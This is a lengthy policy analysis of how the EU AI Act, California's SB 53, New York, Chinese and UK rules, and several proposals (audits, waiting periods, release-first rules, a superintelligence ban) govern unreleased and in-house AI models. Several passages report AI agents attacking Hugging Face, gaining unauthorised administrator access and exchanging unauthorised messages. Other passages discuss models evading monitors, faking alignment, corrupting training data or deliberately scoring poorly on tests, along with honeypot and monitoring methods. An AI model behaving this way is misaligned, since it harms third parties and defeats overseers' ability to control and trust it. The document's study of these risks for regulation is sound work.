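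Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives two reasons for excluding military, defence and national security uses. The EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of member states, and, according to the recital, public international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The exception is large, and in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden consider the Act's reputation for covering every sector not entirely accurate.

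The scope of the exception depends on the word "exclusively". According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog, the EU's Court of Justice has long interpreted security exceptions to EU law strictly. A missile guidance system is outside the Act on any reading. A system that an intelligence service and the police share to track terrorism suspects is probably covered, because law enforcement is not an excluded purpose.

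The exclusion also mentions only AI systems, while the Act's research exclusions mention both systems and models. A company that trained a general-purpose model solely for a defence ministry would therefore have no express exemption from the Act's duties for models. It would have to argue from the broader statement in Article 2(3) that the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. That argument seems strong when a ministry is the only customer, but weaker when the company also sells the model to businesses.

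Recital 24 of the AI Act contains fairly detailed rules for dual-use systems, which have both military and civilian uses. Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, said in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that the Act does not explicitly address these systems, but this is true only of its articles.

Suppose that in January 2028 a navy buys a system built only to find small boats in satellite images. The Act does not apply. In June, a civilian rescue agency borrows the system for two weeks to look for flood survivors. Under the recital, even temporary civilian use brings the system within the Act, and the agency, as the civilian user, should make sure it complies. If the new use is high-risk, the agency will need technical documentation that the developer may never have written or the navy may have classified.

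If a developer sells a civilian system to hospitals and an army later buys a copy, the Act doesn't cover the army's use, but the developer keeps its duties for the civilian product. If the developer markets one system for both civilian and military use from the start, the Act covers the system, but the army may use it for military work without following the Act.

Civilian rules can therefore affect what armies are able to buy. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) warns that military exclusions are porous at best for dual-use technology, and urges defence officials to join debates on civilian AI law.

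### Federal government work under the state laws

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", but the law has no general military exclusion. Legislators added the federal exemption by amendment, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's definition contains the same words.

A large developer that supplies the Pentagon must therefore still publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, but neither the framework nor the reports have to cover risks from the government's own lawful activity. If the Air Force used a model to plan a lawful strike, for example, they would not have to cover the deaths it intended. If the model escaped its operators' control and attacked a hospital's computers, the developer would find it much harder to describe that as lawful government activity.

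Under a separate clause in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Giving the Pentagon a new frontier model for its own work counts as deployment, so the developer would normally have to publish a transparency report. If the contract forbade the developer to reveal that the model existed, the developer could not obey both the contract and the act, so it would not have to publish the report. If the contract kept only some details secret, the developer could redact those and publish the rest.

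The agency and the company write the contract, so they can create such a conflict themselves. New York's act has no equivalent clause, though it also allows redactions for national security. Neither New York's act nor the Illinois bill applies to a government agency that trains its own model.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must apply its principles through their own laws or other measures. The treaty does not cover national defence. Countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law.

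The treaty does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An unreleased model could therefore fall outside the treaty for either of two reasons, depending on who was using it and why.

### China and the United Kingdom

China's main rules on generative AI, which several government departments issued in July 2023, apply to services offered to the public within China that generate text, images, audio, video and other content, according to Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. They do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop and use the technology without offering it to the domestic public. Another translation, AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial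 Intelligence Services*, specifies the mainland, which suggests that a service offered only in Hong Kong would not be covered.

A Chinese laboratory could therefore use an unreleased model throughout its research and have no duties under the measures. California's law at least requires a large developer to have a plan for managing the risks of such use.

The law firm Ashurst notes that the draft measures lacked this exclusion, and that the final text leaves unclear whether "public" includes business customers. A company that sold its model only to factories could not be sure whether the measures applied.

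According to Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures*, the measures do not expressly forbid Chinese companies or consumers to use foreign services. But Article 20 lets regulators take "technical measures" against foreign services that do not comply with Chinese law, which could include blocking them.

China has not replaced these rules with a general AI statute. An amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI that mainly commits the state to supporting research and strengthening supervision. On 4 November 2026, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* reported that China still had no unified national AI law and planned to speed up work on comprehensive legislation.

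The United Kingdom appears to have no statute on frontier AI. In July 2024 the government promised to seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to demand access. General laws on data protection and computer misuse still apply. A British company may also have duties under the EU AI Act if people in the EU use its system's output.

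### One model, four users

A hypothetical San Francisco company with revenue above $500 million and an Irish subsidiary trains a general-purpose model using 3 × 10^26 operations. The model runs on servers in Oregon. The company first gives the model to its own staff, then to an EU country's defence ministry, and finally to a manufacturer in Shanghai. New York's law does not apply at any of these steps because the company has no staff, servers or customers there.

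| User | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | China's 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in San Francisco | Does not apply | In-house clauses apply | Do not apply |
| Staff in Dublin | Covers the system; unsettled for the model | In-house clauses apply | Do not apply |
| Defence ministry, for military planning | Does not cover the ministry's use | Transparency report due | Do not apply |
| Shanghai manufacturer, for its own engineers | Does not apply unless someone uses the output in the EU | No new report unless the model has changed substantially | Probably do not apply |

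The first row covers the case where the results stay in the United States. If the San Francisco staff send the agent's work to colleagues in Dublin who use it, the output trigger brings the system within the EU AI Act, even if nobody in Dublin has logged in. The Act would still require little of an ordinary coding agent.

Under California's law, the model counts as released once the defence ministry gets access, because the ministry is a third party. The company must publish a transparency report by that day, unless the ministry's main purpose is to evaluate the model or help develop it. The exemptions for federal activity and federal contracts do not cover foreign governments. The company keeps any duties it has under the EU Act for the Dublin system, but neither that Act nor any other AI law in this example governs the ministry's military planning. The ministry must still obey the laws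 of war and its own country's law.

The Shanghai manufacturer is outside the Chinese measures as long as it does not offer the model to the public. If it used the model in a customer chatbot, the measures would apply. The American company's position is less certain, because Chinese regulators might treat a business customer as part of the public. US export controls might also prohibit the sale, depending on the rules in force at the time.

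If a Shanghai laboratory had instead trained the model and kept the model and its output in-house in China, neither the EU AI Act nor the Chinese measures would apply. SB 53 has no provision on territory, so it would apply only if a court interpreted it to cover developers anywhere in the world. A London laboratory that kept its model and output in Britain would be in the same position.

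## Who decides that a law applies, and proposals for reporting and audit

The London laboratory would have to decide for itself whether SB 53 applied to it, much as companies in San Francisco do. Each one adds up its own training compute and revenue, then judges whether its staff use a model extensively and whether an accident counts as a critical safety incident.

Regulators depend on these judgments because they need facts about a company's AI to show that they have authority, but they need authority to demand those facts. Kwon and Casper describe this circular problem.

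Even the list of companies that SB 53 covers is uncertain. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a commentary from a legal research institute, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. Brookings estimated that the law covers about five to eight companies. Outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy without compute figures that the other companies have not published.

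### A hiring law that employers applied to themselves

New York City has let the companies it regulates decide whether a law applies to them. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. Each year, these employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by race and sex. They must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

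The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two banks buy the same program for scoring job applicants. One gives the score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between interviews and experience, while the other weights all three equally. Only the first bank needs an audit, and nobody outside either bank can see the weights.

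*Null Compliance* (2024) examined the law a few months after it took effect. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study found 18 employers with published audits and 13 with notices to candidates. Consumer Reports also emailed employers to check for anything the students had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

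These counts do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might have used no such tool, decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or ignored the law. The study calls this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which employers the law covers. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers sent only to people who applied.

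Most of the published audits were favourable. Under a common rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a hiring method deserves investigation if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Only nine of the 386 published ratios fell below that line. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fail the test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer might reasonably prefer the fine to publishing a bad audit, because a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, at $1,500 a day, while a bad audit could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

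The State Comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find other violations, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

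The department also struggled to identify violations by employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The department has since agreed to make most of the recommended changes. The city has a similar difficulty with its own agencies, which it relies on to report the AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

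### How far the lesson carries over to AI developers

A frontier developer has less freedom than a New York employer to decide that the law does not cover it. Training compute is a number that a company cannot change by giving a model's advice less weight. There are also few possible frontier developers, so an official could quickly write to all of them. Disagreements about what counts as training matter mainly to companies close to the threshold.

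The comparison is closer for duties that depend on judgment. If a company decides its in-house use is not yet extensive, it carries out no review, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from a company with no in-house use at all. Similarly, when California's Office of Emergency Services receives no incident reports for several months, it cannot tell whether there were no incidents or whether companies decided that theirs did not need to be reported.

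The Comptroller's review also shows that disclosure achieves little if officials cannot interpret what they receive. City staff missed at least 16 potential problems in documents that were already public, and a safety framework is harder to assess than a table of hiring rates.

AI developers have a similar reason to keep unfavourable findings private, because California is using OpenAI's disclosures against the company in court. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is much higher than the city's, but it is only 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

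### Registration and quarterly summaries

New York State requires large frontier developers to register. Once a developer has registered, officials know whom to question. The state can penalise a developer for failing to register when required, without proving that its model was dangerous. But the company still makes the first judgment about whether it is covered.

But the register mostly lists companies rather than models, so a company with four unreleased models could file the same statement as a company with none. The state could ask each developer to list its frontier models, with their training compute and the date staff first used them. Companies would probably object that the list is a trade secret, since it could show competitors that they had just finished an unusually large training run. Letting companies file the list confidentially would address much of that objection, but the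 public would be no better informed.

California's quarterly summaries give officials more information because they cover the risks of in-house use, but they need not include the underlying evaluation data, methods or incident logs. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring this material, setting criteria for an adequate assessment, and deciding in advance how officials should respond when a report describes certain capabilities.

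Fuller reports would do more damage if they leaked. The California Legislature exempted these reports from public records requests, but hackers could still steal them. SB 53 also lets officials share reports with the Legislature, the Governor, federal bodies and other state agencies, each of which would have to keep its copy secure. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle commercial secrets, although building secure facilities and hiring expert staff takes money and time.

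Officials could instead read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did at OpenAI's. The state would then have no copy to lose, but the company would have more control over what officials saw.

### A template for in-house risk reports

The state laws let companies decide what their in-house assessments contain. In April 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a template by Maheshwari and colleagues for reports that would satisfy California and New York law and the EU's Code of Practice.

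The template asks a company to make a safety case for using a model in-house. The company considers whether the AI might misbehave on its own initiative and whether an insider might misuse or steal the model. For each danger, it assesses means, motive and opportunity. Evidence about an AI's means includes its skill at research and its ability to reason in ways that monitors cannot read. For motive, the company might run "honeypot" tests, which give the model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved. For opportunity, it describes the model's permissions and tests how well the monitoring works.

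A company would report on an in-house system only if it was riskier than anything the company had released. It might be riskier because it was more capable, had fewer safeguards, or came from a training method that made its aims harder to check. If means, motive or opportunity had increased since the last report, the company would send an update within 14 days. Otherwise it would report every three months.

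This would help with the hypothetical company whose weekly gains were each too small to trigger a new assessment. Under the template, the company would compare its current model with the one in its last report, so the gains would be counted together.

Companies would also have to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain why they left out any listed kind of evidence. A regulator could then tell whether a company had considered a test irrelevant or had never thought of running it. To limit compliance costs, companies could reuse recent evaluations and report in detail only on their riskiest system.

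The template's standard for acceptable risk may be difficult to meet. A company has to argue that its in-house system adds little risk beyond that of publicly available AI. But many systems will need a report because they are more capable than public ones, so the company will have to rely on arguments about the system's motive or opportunity to cause harm. Maheshwari and colleagues expect arguments about motive to become the most important as models improve, but acknowledge that motive is hard to measure because models sometimes only pretend to share their developers' aims.

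Under the template, information about insider threats stays confidential, and companies should consider that a misbehaving AI might read their public summaries when deciding what to redact. The template is voluntary, and a company that adopted it would still decide for itself whether a model's risk had increased.

### What employees can report

An employee can contradict a company's account of itself or reveal a model the company never mentioned. LawAI explains that whether SB 53 protects that employee from retaliation depends on their job and what they report.

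| Who makes the report | The company has broken SB 53 | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Protected | Not protected |
| Contractor | Usually not protected | Usually not protected |

The boundary between the first two rows is unclear. LawAI thinks that the first row could cover either anyone who works on information security or only part of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide which.

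Suppose an OpenAI engineer had gone to California's Attorney General in June 2026, after an internal team noticed agents exchanging unauthorised messages. If the engineer reasonably believed that OpenAI was breaking its published safety framework, SB 53 would have protected the report whatever the engineer's job. If the engineer believed only that the agents were dangerous, protection would have required a safety role and reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. A contractor running the same tests would probably have had no protection.

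Earlier drafts covered contractors and board members, but legislators narrowed the bill in September 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that developers worried about trade secrets and employees abusing the protections. The enacted text already limits the risk to trade secrets, because it protects reports to government bodies and to certain people inside the company, not to competitors or the press.

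Any employee can report a breach of SB 53 before it harms anyone, so the newspaper overstates the problem when it says employees are protected only if harm has already occurred or they predict a catastrophe. But the act's protections are still narrower than those in other industries. In aviation, for example, contractors can report any safety hazard.

Kwon and Casper note that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause. But New York may still protect more people than California does, because its general employment law covers contractors and reports of serious danger to even one person, according to LawAI and the San Francisco Public Press.

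California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, although an employee can also sue for damages. Even strong protection would not make whistleblowing a regular source of information, because someone has to notice the problem, understand its legal importance and risk their career to report it.

### Outside audits

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. An auditor can compare a company's records with the promises in its safety framework without waiting for an employee to come forward. The company does not have to send all of those records to the state, which reduces the risk to trade secrets, although the auditor also has to keep the records secure.

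This kind of audit is only as demanding as the framework, which the company writes. The audits are also a year apart, and at the pace Anthropic trained new models in 2026, a company could train a model, use it heavily and replace it before the next audit. The auditor might discover that the company had ignored its framework only when it was too late to change how the company used that model.

Auditors may also hesitate to criticise the companies that pay them. *Null Compliance* cites research on environmental rules under which both regulated companies and outside auditors supplied false data. Standards for auditors could reduce this problem. In September 2026, OpenAI supported California bills on auditor standards and independent safety assessments, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

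### OpenAI's proposal to monitor models in training

On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

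The duty to monitor for serious incidents would begin before release and before any injury, and the definition of such an incident clearly fits the Hugging Face attack. It fits the earlier warning signs less well. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own services without bypassing a third party's controls. The duty to monitor would not have covered that intrusion, though the cybersecurity requirements might have made it harder.

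Monitoring also informs only the developer. California would learn of such conduct only if legislators widened the definition of a critical safety incident, which currently leaves out most thefts of data. Monitoring helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff decided not to stop the test after they received a security alert on 27 June.

### Cost and competition

OpenAI says its new safeguards have required substantial engineering work and computing power and delayed its research, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said similar requirements could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller developers would also have to hire staff and build monitoring systems. He added that the protections might still be necessary.

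OpenAI would have less to change than a company starting from nothing. Its *AI policy window* reports that the company has already expanded its monitoring of models during training and evaluation. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* asked California to exempt smaller developers from duplicative state rules and warned that early-stage teams often could not absorb the costs.

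The burden depends on which companies the rule covers. A training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $56 million to $111 million at the chip prices used earlier. If monitoring took ten engineers at $500,000 a year each, it would cost $5 million a year, or about 5% to 9% of the cost of one run. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the same team. The rule would therefore favour large companies, but it would not affect a startup that trains much smaller models.

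Legislators could limit the duty to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. That would answer the objection about competition, but it would exempt a laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors but had no revenue. Legislators could instead cover every frontier developer and let smaller ones share monitoring tools or buy them from a specialist.

### Reporting failed tests

A duty to report every failed safety test would give companies a reason to run fewer or easier tests. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations designed to bring out deception partly avoids this problem.

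A reporting rule could instead depend on whether the conduct went beyond the test. Suppose a company runs 10,000 trials of an agent's hacking skills. In 3,000 of them the agent breaks into the practice target, which is what the test was meant to measure, and in two it attacks a computer outside the test. If only those two accidents had to be reported, the company could keep testing difficult skills without sending the state thousands of reports. OpenAI's definition makes roughly this distinction by referring to a third party's security controls.

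Fewer reports would also help officials. The 2025 California expert report that influenced SB 53 warned that incidents are hard to define and that governments need enough resources to monitor reports of them, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

A company that ran no tests would still avoid this kind of accident, so a reporting rule works best alongside a duty to test. Companies might also fear that their reports would be used as evidence against them. *Null Compliance* points out that New York employers had no safe harbour (protection from liability) for what their published audits revealed. A full safe harbour for AI developers could block lawsuits like California's against OpenAI. Legislators could instead protect only the report and let the state prove the same facts from other records.

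### Carnegie's advice on putting SB 53 into practice

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, consider how California should use the powers it already has. They describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government to verify their claims. The state can punish companies for false statements, but it has no routine way to discover them.

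The Carnegie report recommends that California go beyond SB 53 by strengthening the organisations that evaluate AI, making sure developers report enough about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. It also identifies early choices that will shape the law, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and which incident reports officials should examine first.

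The 2025 expert report cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees, because they could miss important developers. It described training compute as perhaps the most attractive option. Legislators later added the revenue threshold despite the report's caution.

Several of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, has joined the Office of Emergency Services. LawAI argues that the office needs specialised expertise to evaluate incidents and catastrophic risks, and points out that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

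## Proposals to regulate the company or to delay in-house use

Better reports and audits would give officials more information about a company's unreleased models, but the company could still use a new model internally on the day it finished training. Several proposals would change that by using a trigger other than release. One would impose duties on any company that spends above a set amount on AI research. Others would require a company to wait, or to release a model to the public, before using it to build the next one. A bill in Congress would ban the most capable systems.

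### Duties that follow the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large AI developers, whatever models they make. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and a legislature could instead count only spending on computing.

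They think the main purpose of an early AI law is to help the public and the government learn what the most advanced systems can do and how dangerous they are. Such a law has to apply before anyone knows those things.

A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would not work, because officials would have to establish that a system had those capabilities before they could use the law to investigate whether it did. Developers would also have a reason not to look for them. A trigger based on training compute avoids this problem, but compute is becoming a weaker sign of what a model can do.

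Rules triggered by particular uses don't work well either. They can miss problems such as a tendency to deceive people, which would form during training and which customers could hardly detect. They can also cover too much. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, a small business might have needed an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

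Some risks come from the company as a whole. A developer might guard a powerful training method badly or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might own a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it, and the two could be dangerous together.

Frontier AI companies are few and change more slowly than their models, so a threshold based on company spending would need less updating and would spare startups. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose products can suddenly become risky if the bank is badly run. By contrast, a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time.

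The argument is persuasive about where to look for new dangers. It is weaker if the law is meant to prevent a particular harm, such as a biological attack, because a small company could cause that too. A spending threshold can also be hard to apply. If a search company buys chips for both advertising and AI research, someone has to decide how much of the spending counts as AI. But this matters little for a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI.

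A company-level trigger would suit in-house use because nobody would have to decide when a model was new or who had access to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company might have to report regularly on major new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or deploying, and disclose any major decision likely to increase capability greatly. The company in the earlier example, which retrained its model every Monday, could not avoid reporting by keeping each change small.

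The rule would cover the well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell once its planned spending passed $1 billion a year, but it would not cover ten people who download an open-weight model or steal a closed one. Even if they spent $2 million training it to attack power grids, they would reach only 0.2% of the threshold. The rule could make the theft less likely by requiring the original developer to protect its weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They favour heavy investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient. They also say limits on possessing powerful models might be needed, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries.

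A company that splits itself up is easier to deal with. Suppose it divides $2.4 billion in annual research spending among three subsidiaries, at $800 million each. The sample wording, read literally, covers none of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers the trick would be obvious. Legislators could also add affiliates' spending together, as SB 53 does with revenue. Hiring independent contractors would not help the company much, since payments to them would presumably still count as its own research spending.

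### Making a new model wait

A spending trigger determines which companies have duties, but those duties don't have to include a delay. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a delay. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

Amodei (2026) sets out five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The main passages appear in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it in-house, and the government could block either step if the risk was unacceptable. A company would also have to wait before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities"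 to improve future frontier models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

This would restrict only one kind of use. During the wait, staff could still use the model to fix bugs in products or help with safety research that did not improve future models' capabilities. The company could also release the model.

The quoted clause does not specify exactly when the delay begins. Anthropic's voluntary version, adopted as an experiment, lasts 14 days and begins after training. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei's reason for starting with such a short delay, which is that it stops a new model from immediately improving the next one and gives human researchers time to study the new model first.

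The end of training is hard to date if a company never stops retraining its model. In the earlier example, the model's score rose by three points every Monday. If every version counted as a new model, the company could not use the 18 January version for capability research until 19 March. If no version was "significantly" better than the one before, the delay would not apply to any of them.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published on the forum LessWrong earlier in November, addresses this problem. In the version it describes, a developer regularly saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. It computes a hash of each one, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and files the hash with an auditor. The waiting period before in-house use begins when the hash is filed. The auditor can later check that the model used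 by staff matches a filed hash, without keeping a copy of the weights.

The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving memory, long tasks or large groups of agents, take longer to find. During the wait, the developer could use the checkpoint in-house only for safety testing. This is stricter than Amodei's rule, which would let staff use the model for most other work.

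Training could continue during the wait, but each new checkpoint would have its own fingerprint and its own wait. With a 10-day wait, a developer that filed a checkpoint every Monday would always be working with one between 10 and 17 days old. annawang considered blocking further training too, but rejected the idea because developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing. Improved algorithms would also accumulate unused, which could lead to a sudden jump later.

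The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Weekly gains of three points would therefore add up toward that threshold. Less capable models would be exempt, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

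The longest delay is one of several options in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. In February 2027, for example, a company's researchers could use only models that finished training by May 2026. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop those exemptions if companies could easily abuse them. Companies could keep training new models, but without help from models that finished training in the past nine months. Since companies usually release models within nine months of training them, customers would normally have access to a model before it could help build its successor.

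### How much time a wait would buy

Researchers can keep using the previous model during a wait, which limits how much the wait slows research. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they are based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

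Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a similar result for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They found that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their result adds less support than an independent forecast would, because they used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model.

The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new generation. It is still much shorter than the "extra year or two" that, according to Amodei's September essay, could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay stayed proportional to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days.

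Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the dangerous stretch lasts six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each wait.

Restricting use may still achieve more than delaying training. Lifland estimates that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

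### Release before research use

A company could observe any of these waits without telling the public that a new model existed. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would therefore require a company to keep a model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. A week earlier, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposed a simpler rule with no wait, under which companies could use only publicly released models for in-house research.

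Both proposals respond to the gap between in-house and public models, which Patel expects to grow. Releasing a model takes work that in-house use does not, such as building filters, preparing cloud services and resolving legal questions. A company racing to build the next model may decide this work is not worth the time. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists SB 53 and the EU AI Act among the rules that could also delay release and so widen the gap.

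The main objection is that release spreads dangerous capabilities. Patel answers that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. If a company's monitoring cannot catch the model helping someone make a biological weapon, it cannot be trusted to catch a group of agents corrupting the next model's training data.

This answer is strong if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, but weaker if it comes from the user. For example, a model might never act against its developer but still explain how to alter a virus to anyone who phrases the question cleverly. A company's vetted staff are much less likely to ask that question than members of the public are.

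Patel's rule allows for this by letting companies release a version with more safeguards. For example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research once Fable had been available to the public. But outsiders would be testing Fable, and a company could satisfy the rule with a version so restricted that it revealed little about the in-house version. A law would have to specify how similar the two must be.

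Release also helps competitors, who can use a model for their own research or train on its output. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest drawback, though it tentatively concludes that the benefits of release are greater. Patel suggests that released models might refuse to help with frontier AI research. That would protect the developer's lead but also stop the public from seeing how well the model does the work that most concerns Patel.

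A release-first rule might also lead a company to hurry its safety tests, because each week spent on them before release would postpone work on the next model. Under such a rule, a government order delaying a release, like the export controls on Fable, would stop the company from using the model for research too.

### Banning the most capable systems

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a limit on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. According to Reece, the limit could change as safety methods and human abilities improved. A bill in Congress would set a fixed limit.

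Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 23 September 2026. According to their summary of the bill, a system counts as superintelligence if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if it is easy to modify so that they do. A system also counts if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

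The ban covers development as well as deployment, so a company could break it during training, before anyone used the model. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

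A November 2026 article in the magazine *Reason* claimed that the ban would criminalise today's AI. The claim has some support in the wording of the summary, which does not say which humans to compare a system with. Leading models already match an average adult at programming, mathematics, translation and many other tasks. The claim is harder to support if the comparison is with experts, because OpenAI's agents still could not finish many research tasks alone in October.

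The wording on easy modification widens the definition further, because a developer would have to consider what its model could do with better tools or a little more training. Cappelletti says the ban covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, which is narrower than the sponsors' own summary. Legislators could answer much of the criticism by deleting "match" and naming a standard, such as the performance of the best experts in most fields. Until they do, a company with an existing model might have to destroy it or argue that it is worse than people at enough tasks to fall outside the definition.

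Some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill, but Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Like the other federal bills, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

### The rules compared

| Proposal | Trigger | Systems newly covered | Means of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's company rule | More than $1 billion a year spent on AI research | All general-purpose models at large companies, released or not | Splitting the company; disputing what counts as AI research |
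| Amodei's wait | A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities | New in-house models used to improve later ones | Many small improvements; calling capability research something else |
| annawang's wait | A checkpoint substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait | New checkpoints put to almost any in-house use | Deliberately poor test scores; describing real work as safety testing |
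| AI Futures Project's nine-month rule | Use of a model in AI research | Every model less than nine months old | Disguising AI research as other work |
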